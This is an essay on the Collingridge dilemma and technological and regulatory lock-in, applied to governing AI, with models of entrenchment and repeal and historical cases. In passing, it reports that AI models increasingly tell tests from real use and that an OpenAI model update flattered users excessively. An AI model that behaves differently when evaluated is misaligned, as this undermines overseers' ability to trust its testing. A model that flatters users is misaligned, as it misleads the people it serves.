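# Learning about new AI capabilities before governing them, without locking in bad early choices

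## Why early rules lack knowledge and late rules lack power

The Collingridge dilemma is that nobody knows what a technology's effects will be early in its life, and by the time people do know, the technology has become hard to change. David Collingridge, a researcher at the University of Aston in England, described the problem in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), drawing on nuclear power, air and water pollution and the history of the motor car. Lawyers and policy researchers have since applied it to nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI).

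### An information problem and a power problem

Avoiding a technology's harm requires both knowing about the harm and being able to change the technology. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, presents these two conditions as the starting point for Collingridge's argument that they rarely hold at the same time. In Collingridge's own example, a government in 1908 could easily have changed the design of cars or the way people used them, but it had no way to foresee air pollution, leaded petrol or the effects of mass driving on social life. Decades later anyone could see those effects, but by then, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow". The cause is entrenchment, in which a technology becomes hard to change because people, money and other rules come to depend on it.

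Most governments respond by trying to forecast better. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* counts the conferences, workshops and research institutes on AI risk among these efforts. Collingridge thought such efforts were doomed. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people cannot prove a decision right in advance and can only find out where it went wrong. Errors in forecasts can also go unnoticed. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, retell his example from electricity planning, which he called the "hedging circle". Planners assume high growth in demand, just in case, and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful. The forecast comes true, and nobody learns whether a smaller, more decentralised system would have done as well.

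Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. A decision is corrigible if people can discover and undo a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake costs little while it lasts. When nobody can predict the cost of a remedy, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, since a mistake then wastes less money. Building many small power plants is more corrigible than building a few giant ones, though this loses some economies of scale. He wrote that flexibility is generally expensive.

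Croy's main objection follows from that admission. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either, so a developer who wants to take the most correctable path cannot tell how much to spend on correctability. Croy argues that complete ignorance gives no reason to prefer any path, so one might as well choose at random. He therefore drops the assumption of complete ignorance. Prediction comes in degrees, and someone assessing the electric car in 1990 knew a good deal about it that nobody in 1908 knew about the petrol car.

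Others worry more about time. Just Security warns that a government which relies on reversing its decisions may act too late to prevent harm, and Genus and Stirling concede that small, reversible steps are poorly suited to problems like climate change that need large changes soon. So Collingridge's remedy cannot work alone. Someone still has to estimate roughly how bad the harm might be and how fast the chance of preventing it is shrinking. That is a much smaller job than forecasting a technology's whole social future, which Collingridge believed was impossible.

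### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) restates this problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early risk "entrenching ineffective interventions", while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report is part of a series that governments started at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. It reviews the science on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and makes no policy recommendations.

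Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for the shortage of evidence. Some evidence does not exist yet, because developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour in use, and models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Companies that build the models hold other evidence, such as what data they trained on, which safety problems arose during development, and how the models did on internal tests. Collingridge's dilemma concerns the first kind of evidence, which only emerges with time and use. A government can get the second kind without waiting, by requiring companies to disclose it.

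The restatement also changes both halves of the dilemma. Collingridge's objection to acting early was that nobody knew enough to justify it. Bengio and colleagues add that the early measure may itself remain in place, though elsewhere in the same report they write only that early action might prove ineffective or harmful. The addition matters because a country loses a few years of benefit if its legislature drops a bad rule as soon as the evidence comes in, but the loss could continue indefinitely if the rule stays.

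Collingridge stressed the loss of control that comes from waiting, whereas Bengio and colleagues stress the harm people suffer in the meantime. These problems don't always occur together. A technology may do great damage while remaining easy to change, or it may become entrenched over decades before anyone notices that it hurts them.

### Technologies harden, and so do rules

Anyone deciding when to act therefore has two kinds of entrenchment to watch. A technology becomes harder to change as users, suppliers and neighbouring technologies come to rely on it, and so does a rule as firms, agencies and other laws adapt to it.

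The compute threshold, a number of training operations above which an AI model falls under a rule, shows how a rule might become hard to change by the time its flaws are known. Developers have found that they can improve a model by spending more computing power each time it answers, and Bengio and colleagues note that this may make training compute a worse basis for deciding which models need managing. If legislators can easily change the threshold, the error does little harm. But if companies have sized their models to sit just beneath it and other statutes refer to it, it might stay in law long after it has stopped being useful. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn more generally, in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, that prescriptive rules for a new technology risk freezing early assumptions into law. They add that poorly designed rules can protect established firms,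 which then have a reason to defend those rules.

The fear that a technology will become entrenched is a reason to act soon, but rules can become entrenched too, which is a reason to wait or to act in ways that can be undone later. People arguing about AI policy often mention only one of these risks.

Writers sometimes use "entrenchment" or "lock-in" loosely for other things that call for different responses. One is path dependence, in which early and sometimes accidental steps influence which later options remain practical. George Stephenson built early public railways to the gauge of the colliery wagonways he knew, and more than half of the world's track still follows it. Path dependence explains how a design won, whereas entrenchment is about how hard it would be to replace the design now. A design can become entrenched with no accident in its history, because it was the best available.

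Physical irreversibility makes change impossible, whereas entrenchment makes it difficult but sometimes achievable by a determined government. For example, once a developer publishes the weights of an AI model (the numbers that training produces, which anyone can then copy and run), nobody can recall them.

Lawmaking is also slow, a difficulty scholars call the pacing problem. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Policy analyst Adam Thierer's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) puts part of the blame on citizens, who adopt new tools quickly and soon expect better ones, and part on governments too dysfunctional to adapt. Thierer regards the Collingridge dilemma as essentially the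 pacing problem restated, with more stress on its social causes. Carvão and colleagues list the two as separate difficulties, one of which makes the other worse. Theirs looks like the better reading, because a parliament able to pass laws overnight in 1908 would have had no pacing problem but still would not have known what to put in a law about cars.

### What a society can do early

Governments can respond to a new AI capability in ways that range from doing nothing to banning it, and they have tried most of these. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 leaned toward doing nothing. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) quotes the plan's warning against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". A government can instead require disclosure, as California does of the developers of the most advanced models under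 a law called SB 53. It can also require testing before release, or run a regulatory sandbox, where a limited set of firms or uses operate under relaxed rules while officials supervise them and observe the results.

Stronger measures limit what people may do. Some laws restrict particular uses, such as self-driving vehicles, medical devices or, in another California statute, companion chatbots that talk with children. A pause stops development or release for a time. Just Security compared a possible ban on general AI to the ban on human cloning, and observed that no major jurisdiction had imposed such a ban on AI, either because the threat did not seem immediate or because the research might move abroad. A legislature can also write one broad law for the whole field. The EU AI Act sorts systems by risk and sets stricter duties for uses in areas such as employment, healthcare and education.

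These options differ in how much we learn from them, as well as in how cautious they are. Disclosure and testing produce evidence, which shortens the period of ignorance. A pause allows more time for research, but yields knowledge only if someone does that research. Doing nothing leaves no bad rule to undo, but the technology keeps spreading and may become hard to change even without a rule. A broad law can address the most harm, but it also gives other people the most to build on, which makes it harder to undo. Several governments have begun with disclosure, evaluations and incident reporting. Bengio and colleagues caution that these schemes are too recent to be sure how useful they are in practice, so for now the case for starting with them rests mainly on how little harm a mistake would do.

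### How far the dilemma holds

Experience since 1980 has been kinder than a strict reading of Collingridge would allow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, sets out the objection at length. Early ignorance is often only partial, because a new technology can do harm in old ways: its emissions, wastes and energy use obey chemistry and physics that people already understand. (The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in the 1920s that lead poisoning from petrol would come on gradually, as the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts.)

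Late control can still work. The UCLA article puts deaths from respiratory illness caused by American coal-fired power at 23,600 in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, and credits the fall to tighter controls on an industry that was already very old. Eguiluz and colleagues put a passenger's chance of a fatal crash on each departure at 1 in 25,000 in the United States or Canada in 1959, and at about 1 in 29 million in the United States and the EU in recent years. They credit successive safety rules, though better engines and navigation must account for part of the improvement. They cite the case as support for regulating AI early, but most of those rules came after planes had been crashing for decades, so it instead supports the view that late rules can work.

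According to the UCLA article, such cases refute the extreme claim that adequate control is impossible, but not the milder claim that knowledge and control are in tension, more in some cases than in others. The tension is weak where the causes of harm are familiar, or where engineers can build precaution into a modest number of well-run facilities, as they have with reactors and airliners. It is strong where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people and governments react, and where the capability is diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI seems to fit at least the last two descriptions. The successes also depended on the damage building up without sudden collapse while the controls caught up. A success that still leaves 13,200 people dead in a year is close to what Collingridge meant by costly and slow.

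Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find a different weakness. Collingridge does not define "early" and "late" very precisely. An official who accepts his argument still has to work out, for the technology at hand, whether there are ten years left to act or ten months.

An objection about values is harder to answer. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) studied how people gave new meanings to privacy as they argued online about Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display. If technologies regularly change how people understand values such as privacy, waiting for the facts will not settle whether a technology is harmful, because the people who finally have the facts may judge them by standards that the technology helped to form. A critic of the car in 1908 might have failed to predict both the traffic and how much noise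 and danger in the street people would come to think normal.

Kudina and Verbeek propose watching how people talk about a value while a technology is still new, and using that as a limited guide to where the value is heading. Online arguments about one gadget that never sold widely are weak evidence of how fast values usually shift. But the possibility that they shift is a good reason to write down at the start what would count as harm, so that later reviewers can tell whether the facts have changed or the standard has.

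A policymaker facing a new capability first has to estimate how soon the technology will become hard to change and how hard an early rule would be to remove, then use both estimates to decide whether to act now or keep options open. The next step is to decide how fast to let the technology spread, how much evidence to require before acting, and what research must be completed during a waiting period. Drafting comes last because the form of a first rule depends on how likely it is to need revising.

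## Judging how fast a technology becomes hard to change

People who wait to learn more about a technology usually lose the chance to prevent some of its harm. The locked-in share, written *e*, is the fraction of preventable harm that they can no longer prevent after waiting. If a rule adopted today would prevent 100 injuries, but the same rule adopted after three years of study would prevent only 60, then *e* is 0.4.

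That figure, *e*, combines two losses. Some people get hurt while the study is under way, and by the time the results arrive, the technology may have become so hard to change that officials can stop only part of the harm still to come. Let *w* be the share of preventable harm that occurs during the wait, and *k* the share of the remainder that late action cannot prevent. Then *e* = *w* + (1 − *w*)*k*. If a tenth of the harm occurs during the wait and late action cannot prevent a third of the rest, *e* is 0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓, which is 0.4 again.

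An official can estimate *w* from how long the research will take and how many people will use the technology in the meantime. *k* is harder to estimate because it depends on how entrenchment works.

A technology can be entrenched and still have a low *e*. Replacing the world's petrol cars would be very expensive this year and about as expensive next year, so another year of study would lose little beyond the harm the cars do in that year. The value of *e* is high when a technology is about to become much harder to change, so estimating it for more than one length of wait is useful. Estimates of 0.1 after one year and 0.6 after three, for example, show roughly when the research has to finish.

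### What makes change expensive

Many technologies get better or cheaper the more people use them, because makers learn from experience. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. A rival that starts later has to compete with the improved technology, even if the rival's basic design is better.

Network effects are gains that users get from one another. In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert gives the example of farmers who control pests with predatory insects instead of chemicals. Pesticide drifting from the next field kills the insects, so a farmer who wants to stop spraying needs the neighbours to stop too. Where many farms lie close together, persuading them all may not be worth the effort.

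Sunk capital is money already spent on equipment. Owners keep old machines running because an old machine only has to cover its running costs, whereas a replacement has to earn back its whole price. This delays change only until the machines wear out, but the delay is much longer when the parts have to fit together. Railways almost never replace all their track and trains at once, so each new train has to fit the old track. Puffert cites an estimate of $5 billion for converting Spain's railways to its neighbours' gauge.

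Skills and habits can outlast any machine. People who have spent months learning one way of working resist learning another, and employers buy equipment that suits the workers they can hire.

Some people also profit from the existing arrangement and can defend it. Until the mid-twentieth century, British railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons, many of which belonged to the collieries. Regulations obliged the railways to carry these wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. The historian Peter Scott, cited by Puffert, calculated that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent. Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited from them. Change was expensive mainly because ownership was divided. The railways would have saved little until they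 had replaced a large proportion of the wagons, and they could not do that alone. After the Second World War the government nationalised the railways and the coal mines, and the small wagons soon disappeared.

Finally, nobody can take back some things once they are released, such as a published design or the lead that car exhausts left in roadside soil. For these, the number of users hardly matters, because *k* can jump on the day of release.

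The number of people who would have to change also matters. Rafols, van Zwanenberg and colleagues (2009), in *The missing link in nanomaterials governance*, contrast technologies made by a few identifiable firms with nanomaterials, which pass through long chains of manufacturers who each find new uses for them. They doubt that anyone could steer nanomaterials toward a chosen outcome. They also point out that lock-in can occur separately at each stage, for instance in the material, the factory or the kind of product. An estimate of *e* should therefore specify what would have to change.

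### How a few early adopters can settle the outcome

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur used a simple model to show that when competing technologies have increasing returns, chance events can lock an economy into one that is not necessarily the best.

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each keeps whatever they choose. Half of them, called R types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, called S types, prefer B. Everyone also gains from the earlier adopters of the technology they pick.

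Suppose that R types initially get a value of 10 from technology A and 8 from technology B, S types get 8 from A and 10 from B, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. Suppose also that adopters follow their own taste in a tie. While the two technologies have similar numbers of adopters, everyone picks the one they naturally prefer. But if the first three adopters happen to be R types, A leads by three adopters. The next S type would get 11 from A and only 10 from B, so they pick A despite their taste for B. That widens the lead, and everyone afterwards picks A too.

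The first three adopters have a one in eight chance of all being R types and the same chance of all being S types, so they decide the market in a quarter of cases. On average, it takes nine adopters to decide it. If the first adopter is an R type, A's chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and if the second is also an R type, it rises to 5/6.

A more popular technology is more likely to win the market, but it can still lose. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives a formula for each technology's odds of winning when one type of adopter is more common. With the numbers above, if six in ten adopters prefer A, B still takes the market 23 percent of the time.

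These results depend heavily on how much each adopter adds. In the payoffs that Puffert adapts from Arthur, an adopter adds only 0.1 instead of 1. A technology then needs a lead of more than 20 to lock in, which takes 441 adoptions on average, and a technology that six in ten people prefer loses about once in 5,000 tries. Someone estimating *e* can usefully compare how much each new user improves a technology for the next with how much people's needs differ. If the improvement is large relative to the differences in needs, the outcome may be settled while the technology still looks insignificant.

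The cost of reversing the outcome keeps growing afterwards. When A leads by three, a government could bring S types back to B by paying each slightly more than 1. When A leads by 13, it would have to pay each more than 11. Arthur (1983) concluded in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that small subsidies cannot revive an excluded technology, while large subsidies may drive out the dominant technology and create the opposite problem.

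Lock-in is not inevitable, even in theory. Arthur noted that two competing technologies can both survive if the gains from experience run out. If a technology instead becomes less attractive as more people use it, as hydroelectric power does once the good dam sites are taken, the two end up sharing the market.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenge a different assumption, that adopters consider only what they would get today. In another of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Each newcomer chooses A, although B would be worth more to everyone once it had over thirty users. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that B's owner could pay early adopters and recover the money from later customers. With these payoffs, subsidies totalling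 about 63 would be enough, since B would attract people unaided from the twenty-first adopter onward.

That reply works well when somebody knows B's future value, but Puffert answers that with new products usually nobody does. The reply also works less well when the concern is harm, because an investor can profit from a technology that pleases its users but has no one to charge for a better design that mainly protects bystanders.

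### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) reports that experts consider light water inferior to other technologies, and attributes its dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development.

The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and chose one cooled by pressurised water. Its first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, went to sea in 1955. The US government also wanted to demonstrate a peaceful use of the atom before its Cold War rivals did, and its engineers knew water-cooled reactors best. The government paid for most of the country's first full-scale civilian reactor, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. In the 1960s manufacturers offered complete power stations at fixed prices, some at a loss, to win customers. Each order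 gave engineers more experience with water-cooled reactors, which made them the sensible choice for the next order.

People at the time knew of alternatives. Britain opened a gas-cooled station at Calder Hall in 1956, and Canada was developing reactors that used heavy water. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* reports that gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate. But nobody knew which design would be cheapest or safest after equal development. The US Atomic Energy Commission started building several experimental types in the 1950s, yet electricity companies were ordering light-water reactors in bulk before anyone had comparable experience with the other designs. Cowan had scientific and engineering reasons to think that a rival might have done better, but there is no way to test this.

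The case only partly fits Arthur's model. Learning by experience did strengthen an early lead, but a navy and a government had created that lead deliberately, for reasons largely unrelated to cheap electricity. Another design could have caught up at moderate cost during the roughly ten years between the Nautilus and the rush of commercial orders.

### QWERTY and the test of a known alternative

The most famous example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard, which economists have argued about for decades. According to David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the inventor Christopher Sholes arranged the letters to stop an early typewriter's metal bars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had hardly more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival keyboards were on the way. One of them, the "Ideal", had ten letters in its middle row that could spell over 70 percent of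 English words.

Touch typing came next, and teachers taught it on the QWERTY layout from the start. Offices bought machines that suited trained typists, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as better mechanisms were removing the jamming problem that had led to it. Manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew because rearranging keys was cheaper than retraining typists.

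David went further and called QWERTY the wrong system. August Dvorak had patented another layout in 1932, and David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days. The Library of Congress (2023) puts the reported rise in output at about 74 percent.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the records and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. An account on the Independent Institute's website adds that Dvorak himself conducted the Navy experiments while owning the patent, and that a careful government study in 1956 found QWERTY typists about as fast as Dvorak typists or faster. Puffert reports that the Dvorak keyboard's advantage was two to six percent in the studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite, and about ten percent in an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman.

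Whether switching makes sense depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose a typist loses four weeks of work to retraining. A 74 percent gain makes up the loss in five to six weeks, but a 5 percent gain takes eighty weeks. Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the better argument here, since an office that kept QWERTY was probably making a sound decision.

Their account of how QWERTY won in the first place is weaker. Puffert notes that they never addressed David's point about independent typing teachers. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but gave no evidence that any did so in the years that mattered. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient answers to the problems of their time. David replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical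 economics’* that critics had mostly misunderstood what path dependence implies for policy. QWERTY is fairly good evidence that trained workers can keep a standard in place long after its original purpose has gone, though it does little to show that markets choose badly.

Liebowitz and Margolis then sorted path dependence into three degrees, according to whether anyone could have done better:

- **First degree:** an early choice still shapes what people do, and there is nothing to regret.
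- **Second degree:** the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that when they made it.
- **Third degree:** someone knew of a better option that people could feasibly have adopted, and they did not adopt it.

In their view only the third is a genuine market failure, and it is rare.

A practical test is therefore whether a better option was known and affordable at the time. For reactors, people knew of other options but did not know they were better, so the sensible response in 1955 would have been to keep paying for trials of several designs. For the coal wagons, engineers knew of a better option but the railways could not afford it under the existing property rules, so the remedy was to change those rules. If people know of a better option and can afford it but still don't adopt it, they probably need a common deadline or standard so that they all switch together.

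The test is more useful when someone applies it before the choice becomes hard to change, and records which alternatives exist, what they would cost and what nobody has tested. It does not measure *e*, because a technology can be the best one available to its users and still harm other people in ways that become steadily more expensive to stop.

### Applying this to AI

Some parts of AI become hard to change much faster than others. Model weights do so as soon as they are published, because they can't be recalled. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model called R1. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company that month to stop processing Italians' data, but the order could not affect copies of the model that other people had downloaded. By February the American company Perplexity had retrained R1 to answer questions that the original avoided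 because of Chinese censorship, and had published the new version. When OpenAI prepared to publish weights of its own later that year, it first trained versions to be as dangerous as it could make them, to see what a malicious user might achieve.

A published model can still lose importance as newer models overtake it, and the largest models need expensive hardware to run. So *k* is close to 1 for the existence of copies, but it may be much lower for the harm people do with them.

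A model that runs only on its developer's computers is far easier to change. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days, after users found that it flattered them excessively. Removing the whole model was harder. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT. Many users protested, some of whom said they had lost a companion, and OpenAI quickly restored the model for paying subscribers. It finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. By its own count, only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day, though that figure somewhat understates the attachment because only subscribers could choose it by then. Users' habits had delayed the removal by about six months. The episode shows that people can quickly become attached to a particular model, but also that a determined company can still remove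 it.

The money committed to data centres is a slower and probably stronger force. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when he expected its annualised revenue to be a little over $20 billion. A company can honour commitments that large only if AI use grows enormously, so it and its suppliers have a strong reason to oppose rules that would slow that growth. The buildings and chips can run a safer model as readily as a dangerous one, so this spending makes it harder to reduce the total use of AI but does much less to entrench any one model.

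Workers can come to depend on a technology by losing the skills they need to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before its introduction to 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall, and we can't tell from it whether the skill would return with practice. But if the effect is real, the doctors were becoming worse at working without the tool within months of getting it.

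Business customers, however, have switched AI suppliers quickly. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025 that OpenAI's share of business use of language models had fallen from 50 percent to 25 percent since late 2023, while Anthropic's had risen from 12 percent to 32 percent. Home video is an older example. Liebowitz and Margolis recount that Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but that VHS, a rival format with longer tapes, began outselling it within months of arriving. When customers can choose again and the products differ in something they care about, an early lead is much less secure than in Arthur's model.

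Menlo also found that only 11 percent of the businesses it surveyed had switched supplier in the past year. The market seems to have moved mostly through new spending. Switching models does not make a business less dependent on AI. A company might be able to replace its supplier in a week and still be unable to operate without any model. So *e* may be low for a rule about one company's model but much higher for a rule that would remove the capability from workplaces.

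A rough calculation shows how much the form of release can matter. Suppose a model's ability to imitate voices would do harm evenly over ten years, and research will take two, so *w* is 0.2. If the model stays on its developer's computers, officials might prevent 90 percent of the remaining harm, which makes *e* 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.28. If the developer publishes the weights and officials can later prevent only 30 percent, *e* is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.76. The percentages are guesses, but *e* would still be higher in the second case after a plausible error in any of them.

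### Signs that the share is rising

What users would lose by leaving a technology is a more informative sign of how hard it is becoming to change than the growth in its number of users, which people usually watch. Evaluators can estimate that loss by checking, for example, how many users could move their records elsewhere or do the job another way. User numbers can mislead because a technology with many users may still be replaced and one with few may still become entrenched. Betamax lost after having nearly all the users, while QWERTY was on only a few thousand machines a little over a decade before it became the standard.

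A better sign is that other people have begun to build on the technology. Colleges teach it, employers ask for it in job advertisements, and other companies sell products that work only with it. For typewriters in 1890, the number of typing schools would have been a useful measure. With AI, though, much of this investment may carry over from one model to another, in which case it entrenches AI in general but is weak evidence that any particular system is hard to replace.

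An official can also check whether the old way of working is disappearing by looking for closed training programmes, cancelled maintenance contracts and staff whom employers have not replaced. Some of these losses are harmless because the old method was worse and nobody will want it back. To find out which losses matter, a hospital or an office can work without the tool for a day and measure what goes wrong, although a single day will miss skills that fade slowly.

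To judge whether owners will resist change, officials should look for money already spent on equipment that has no other use. Long contracts and large construction plans are weaker evidence, because companies can renegotiate or cancel them and announce big numbers partly to impress investors and rivals.

Public protest is easy to notice, but it doesn't reliably show how hard a technology is to change. GPT-4o's few defenders protested loudly but lost. The colliery owners had little need to protest, because their legal rights to compensation protected their wagons for decades. Download counts for published weights are also unreliable, because they include automated and repeated downloads, and a single copy may be enough to cause harm if someone misuses it.

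The most direct sign is how fast the cost of removing or replacing the technology is rising. An official can ask for an estimate of that cost every six months. The people best able to give one are usually those who sell the technology or depend on it, and they have a reason to exaggerate. A second estimate from a competitor helps, as does asking how much of the cost comes from the technology and how much from contracts and property rules that a legislature could change.

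## Judging how hard an early rule will be to change

The repeal chance, *r*, is the probability that lawmakers remove a rule once evidence shows it is unnecessary. If ten rules prove unnecessary and lawmakers remove three of them, *r* is 0.3. An estimate of *r* needs a time limit, because a rule repealed forty years after everyone knows it is useless has already done most of its damage. For AI, five years after the evidence arrives seems a sensible limit.

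Removing a rule takes two steps. Someone with the power to propose a change has to take the matter up, and the proposal then has to get past everyone who can block it. If *a* is the chance of the first step and *v* is the chance of the second once the first has happened, the chance of removal is *r* = *a* × *v*. If there is a 50 percent chance that a legislator takes up the repeal and a 40 percent chance that it then passes, *r* is 0.2. Estimating the two chances separately helps because they have different remedies. A scheduled review makes it more likely that someone looks at the rule, but it doesn't make a hostile senate more likely to vote for repeal.

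Lawmakers can also keep a law and change one number in it, so an estimate of *r*, like an estimate of *e*, should specify what would have to change.

### Why rules outlast their reasons

The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) took Arthur's account of how technologies lock in and applied it to politics. Four things each make a new law harder to abandon: it is expensive to set up, officials and firms get better at working with it, it becomes more useful as other people fit their own arrangements around it, and everyone plans on it staying.

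Pierson also argued that politics lacks much of what corrects bad choices in markets. A badly run firm loses customers to a competitor, but people who dislike a law usually can't switch to a different one. Trial and error also works poorly in politics, because so many laws and events affect any result that nobody can be sure which one to blame. Investors also can't subsidise a better law and profit later, the way Liebowitz and Margolis proposed they could with a better technology, because nobody can patent a law.

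The most visible obstacles to repeal are veto points, the people or bodies whose agreement a change requires. Repealing an ordinary federal statute in the United States requires the agreement of the House of Representatives, usually sixty of the hundred senators, and the president. If each had a 70 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, *v* would be about one in three. Their decisions are not really independent, since one party sometimes controls all three, but each extra veto point can only lower the odds.

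Some groups gain from a rule and will defend it. A company that has paid to comply has little to gain from repeal, and other businesses exist only because of the rule. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Illinois will soon require developers of the most advanced AI models to hire independent auditors. The requirement may be good policy, but it will also create a trade whose income depends on it.

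Such groups can last a long time. Pierson cites a study by Theda Skocpol of American voluntary associations that had ever enrolled more than 1 percent of the population (0.5 percent for single-sex groups). Of the forty founded before 1900, ten still exceeded that threshold a century or more later. These were the most successful associations of their day, so the typical lobby probably doesn't last as long.

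A rule also becomes harder to change once judges have ruled on what a phrase in it means. Companies then rely on the ruling as much as on the statute, and a legislature that wants a different result has to overturn both.

Other lawmakers also borrow from existing rules. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, observes that governments surprised by events often turn to existing institutions and legal texts because that is quicker than creating new ones. Ramzanali and Lenhart call the accumulated result "regulatory debt". A definition that five later statutes have borrowed is harder to correct than one that appears in a single act, because someone has to work out how the correction would affect those five.

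### Evidence from close referendums

The economist Zachary Freitas-Groff measured how long policies last by comparing those that barely won a public vote with those that barely lost. He collected more than 800 state policies that Americans voted on since 1900, all decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Whether a measure gets 50.5 or 49.5 percent is largely luck, so the narrow winners and losers should be alike on average, and any later difference between them comes from the vote itself. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

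Just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force a hundred years after the vote, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed at a later attempt, mostly within the first few years or decades, but after that the gap hardly narrowed. So for roughly four in ten policies, a small difference in the vote decided whether the policy was law a century later.

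These figures do not measure *r* directly, because many of the surviving policies were presumably worth keeping. But they allow a rough estimate under some strong assumptions: a share *b* of the policies are bad, nobody later repeals a good policy or adopts a bad one, and lawmakers have the same chance *r* of repealing a bad policy that passed as of adopting a good one that was rejected. After a century, the share in force is then 1 − *br* among the narrow winners and (1 − *b*)*r* among the narrow losers. Setting these equal to 0.8 and 0.4 gives *r* = 0.6 and *b* = ⅓.

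So a bad policy would have a 60 percent chance of repeal over a hundred years, or only about 9 percent per decade if the chance were spread evenly. The chance in the first decade is probably higher, because lawmakers seem to correct most mistakes early if they correct them at all. But a bad law gains defenders once it passes, which could make repealing it harder than passing a good law that failed the first time.

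Freitas-Groff found no sign that policies build their own support over time or that voters change their minds. His data best fit the explanation that people stop paying attention after the vote. In the terms used here, he blames a low *a*, while Pierson mostly blames a low *v*. Freitas-Groff has much stronger evidence, at least for referendums, where the voters who passed a measure can usually be asked again. Pierson's account may fit better where a law requires expensive equipment or creates a new profession.

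Policies with a large effect on public budgets lasted about as long as those with a small effect. Policies that drew a lot of news coverage before the vote, or affected many people directly, were less persistent. When Freitas-Groff excluded policies that had arguably become obsolete, the rest looked even more durable, because legislatures often repeal obsolete laws. This gives some hope that a plainly outdated AI rule will be repealed. He found a similar pattern in smaller samples of laws passed by Congress and referendums abroad, though bills that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form.

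None of this evidence concerns a technology that changes every few months. AI gets far more attention than most subjects of state referendums, which should raise *a* for the best-known AI laws. But a technical definition deep in a statute may get no more attention than a clause about county boundaries.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1984, six years after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation, a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. The primitive streak, the first sign of the body's axis, appears at about that point, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. The biology did not require the committee to choose this limit. The committee wrote that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". Parliament made the limit law in 1990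 and kept it when it revised the act in 2008. At least a dozen countries have adopted the same limit in law.

For about thirty years the limit barely affected research, because researchers could not keep an embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and ended the experiments because of the rule. Researchers now had a reason to want more time, since the third and fourth weeks of development are hard to study in any other way and many pregnancies fail early.

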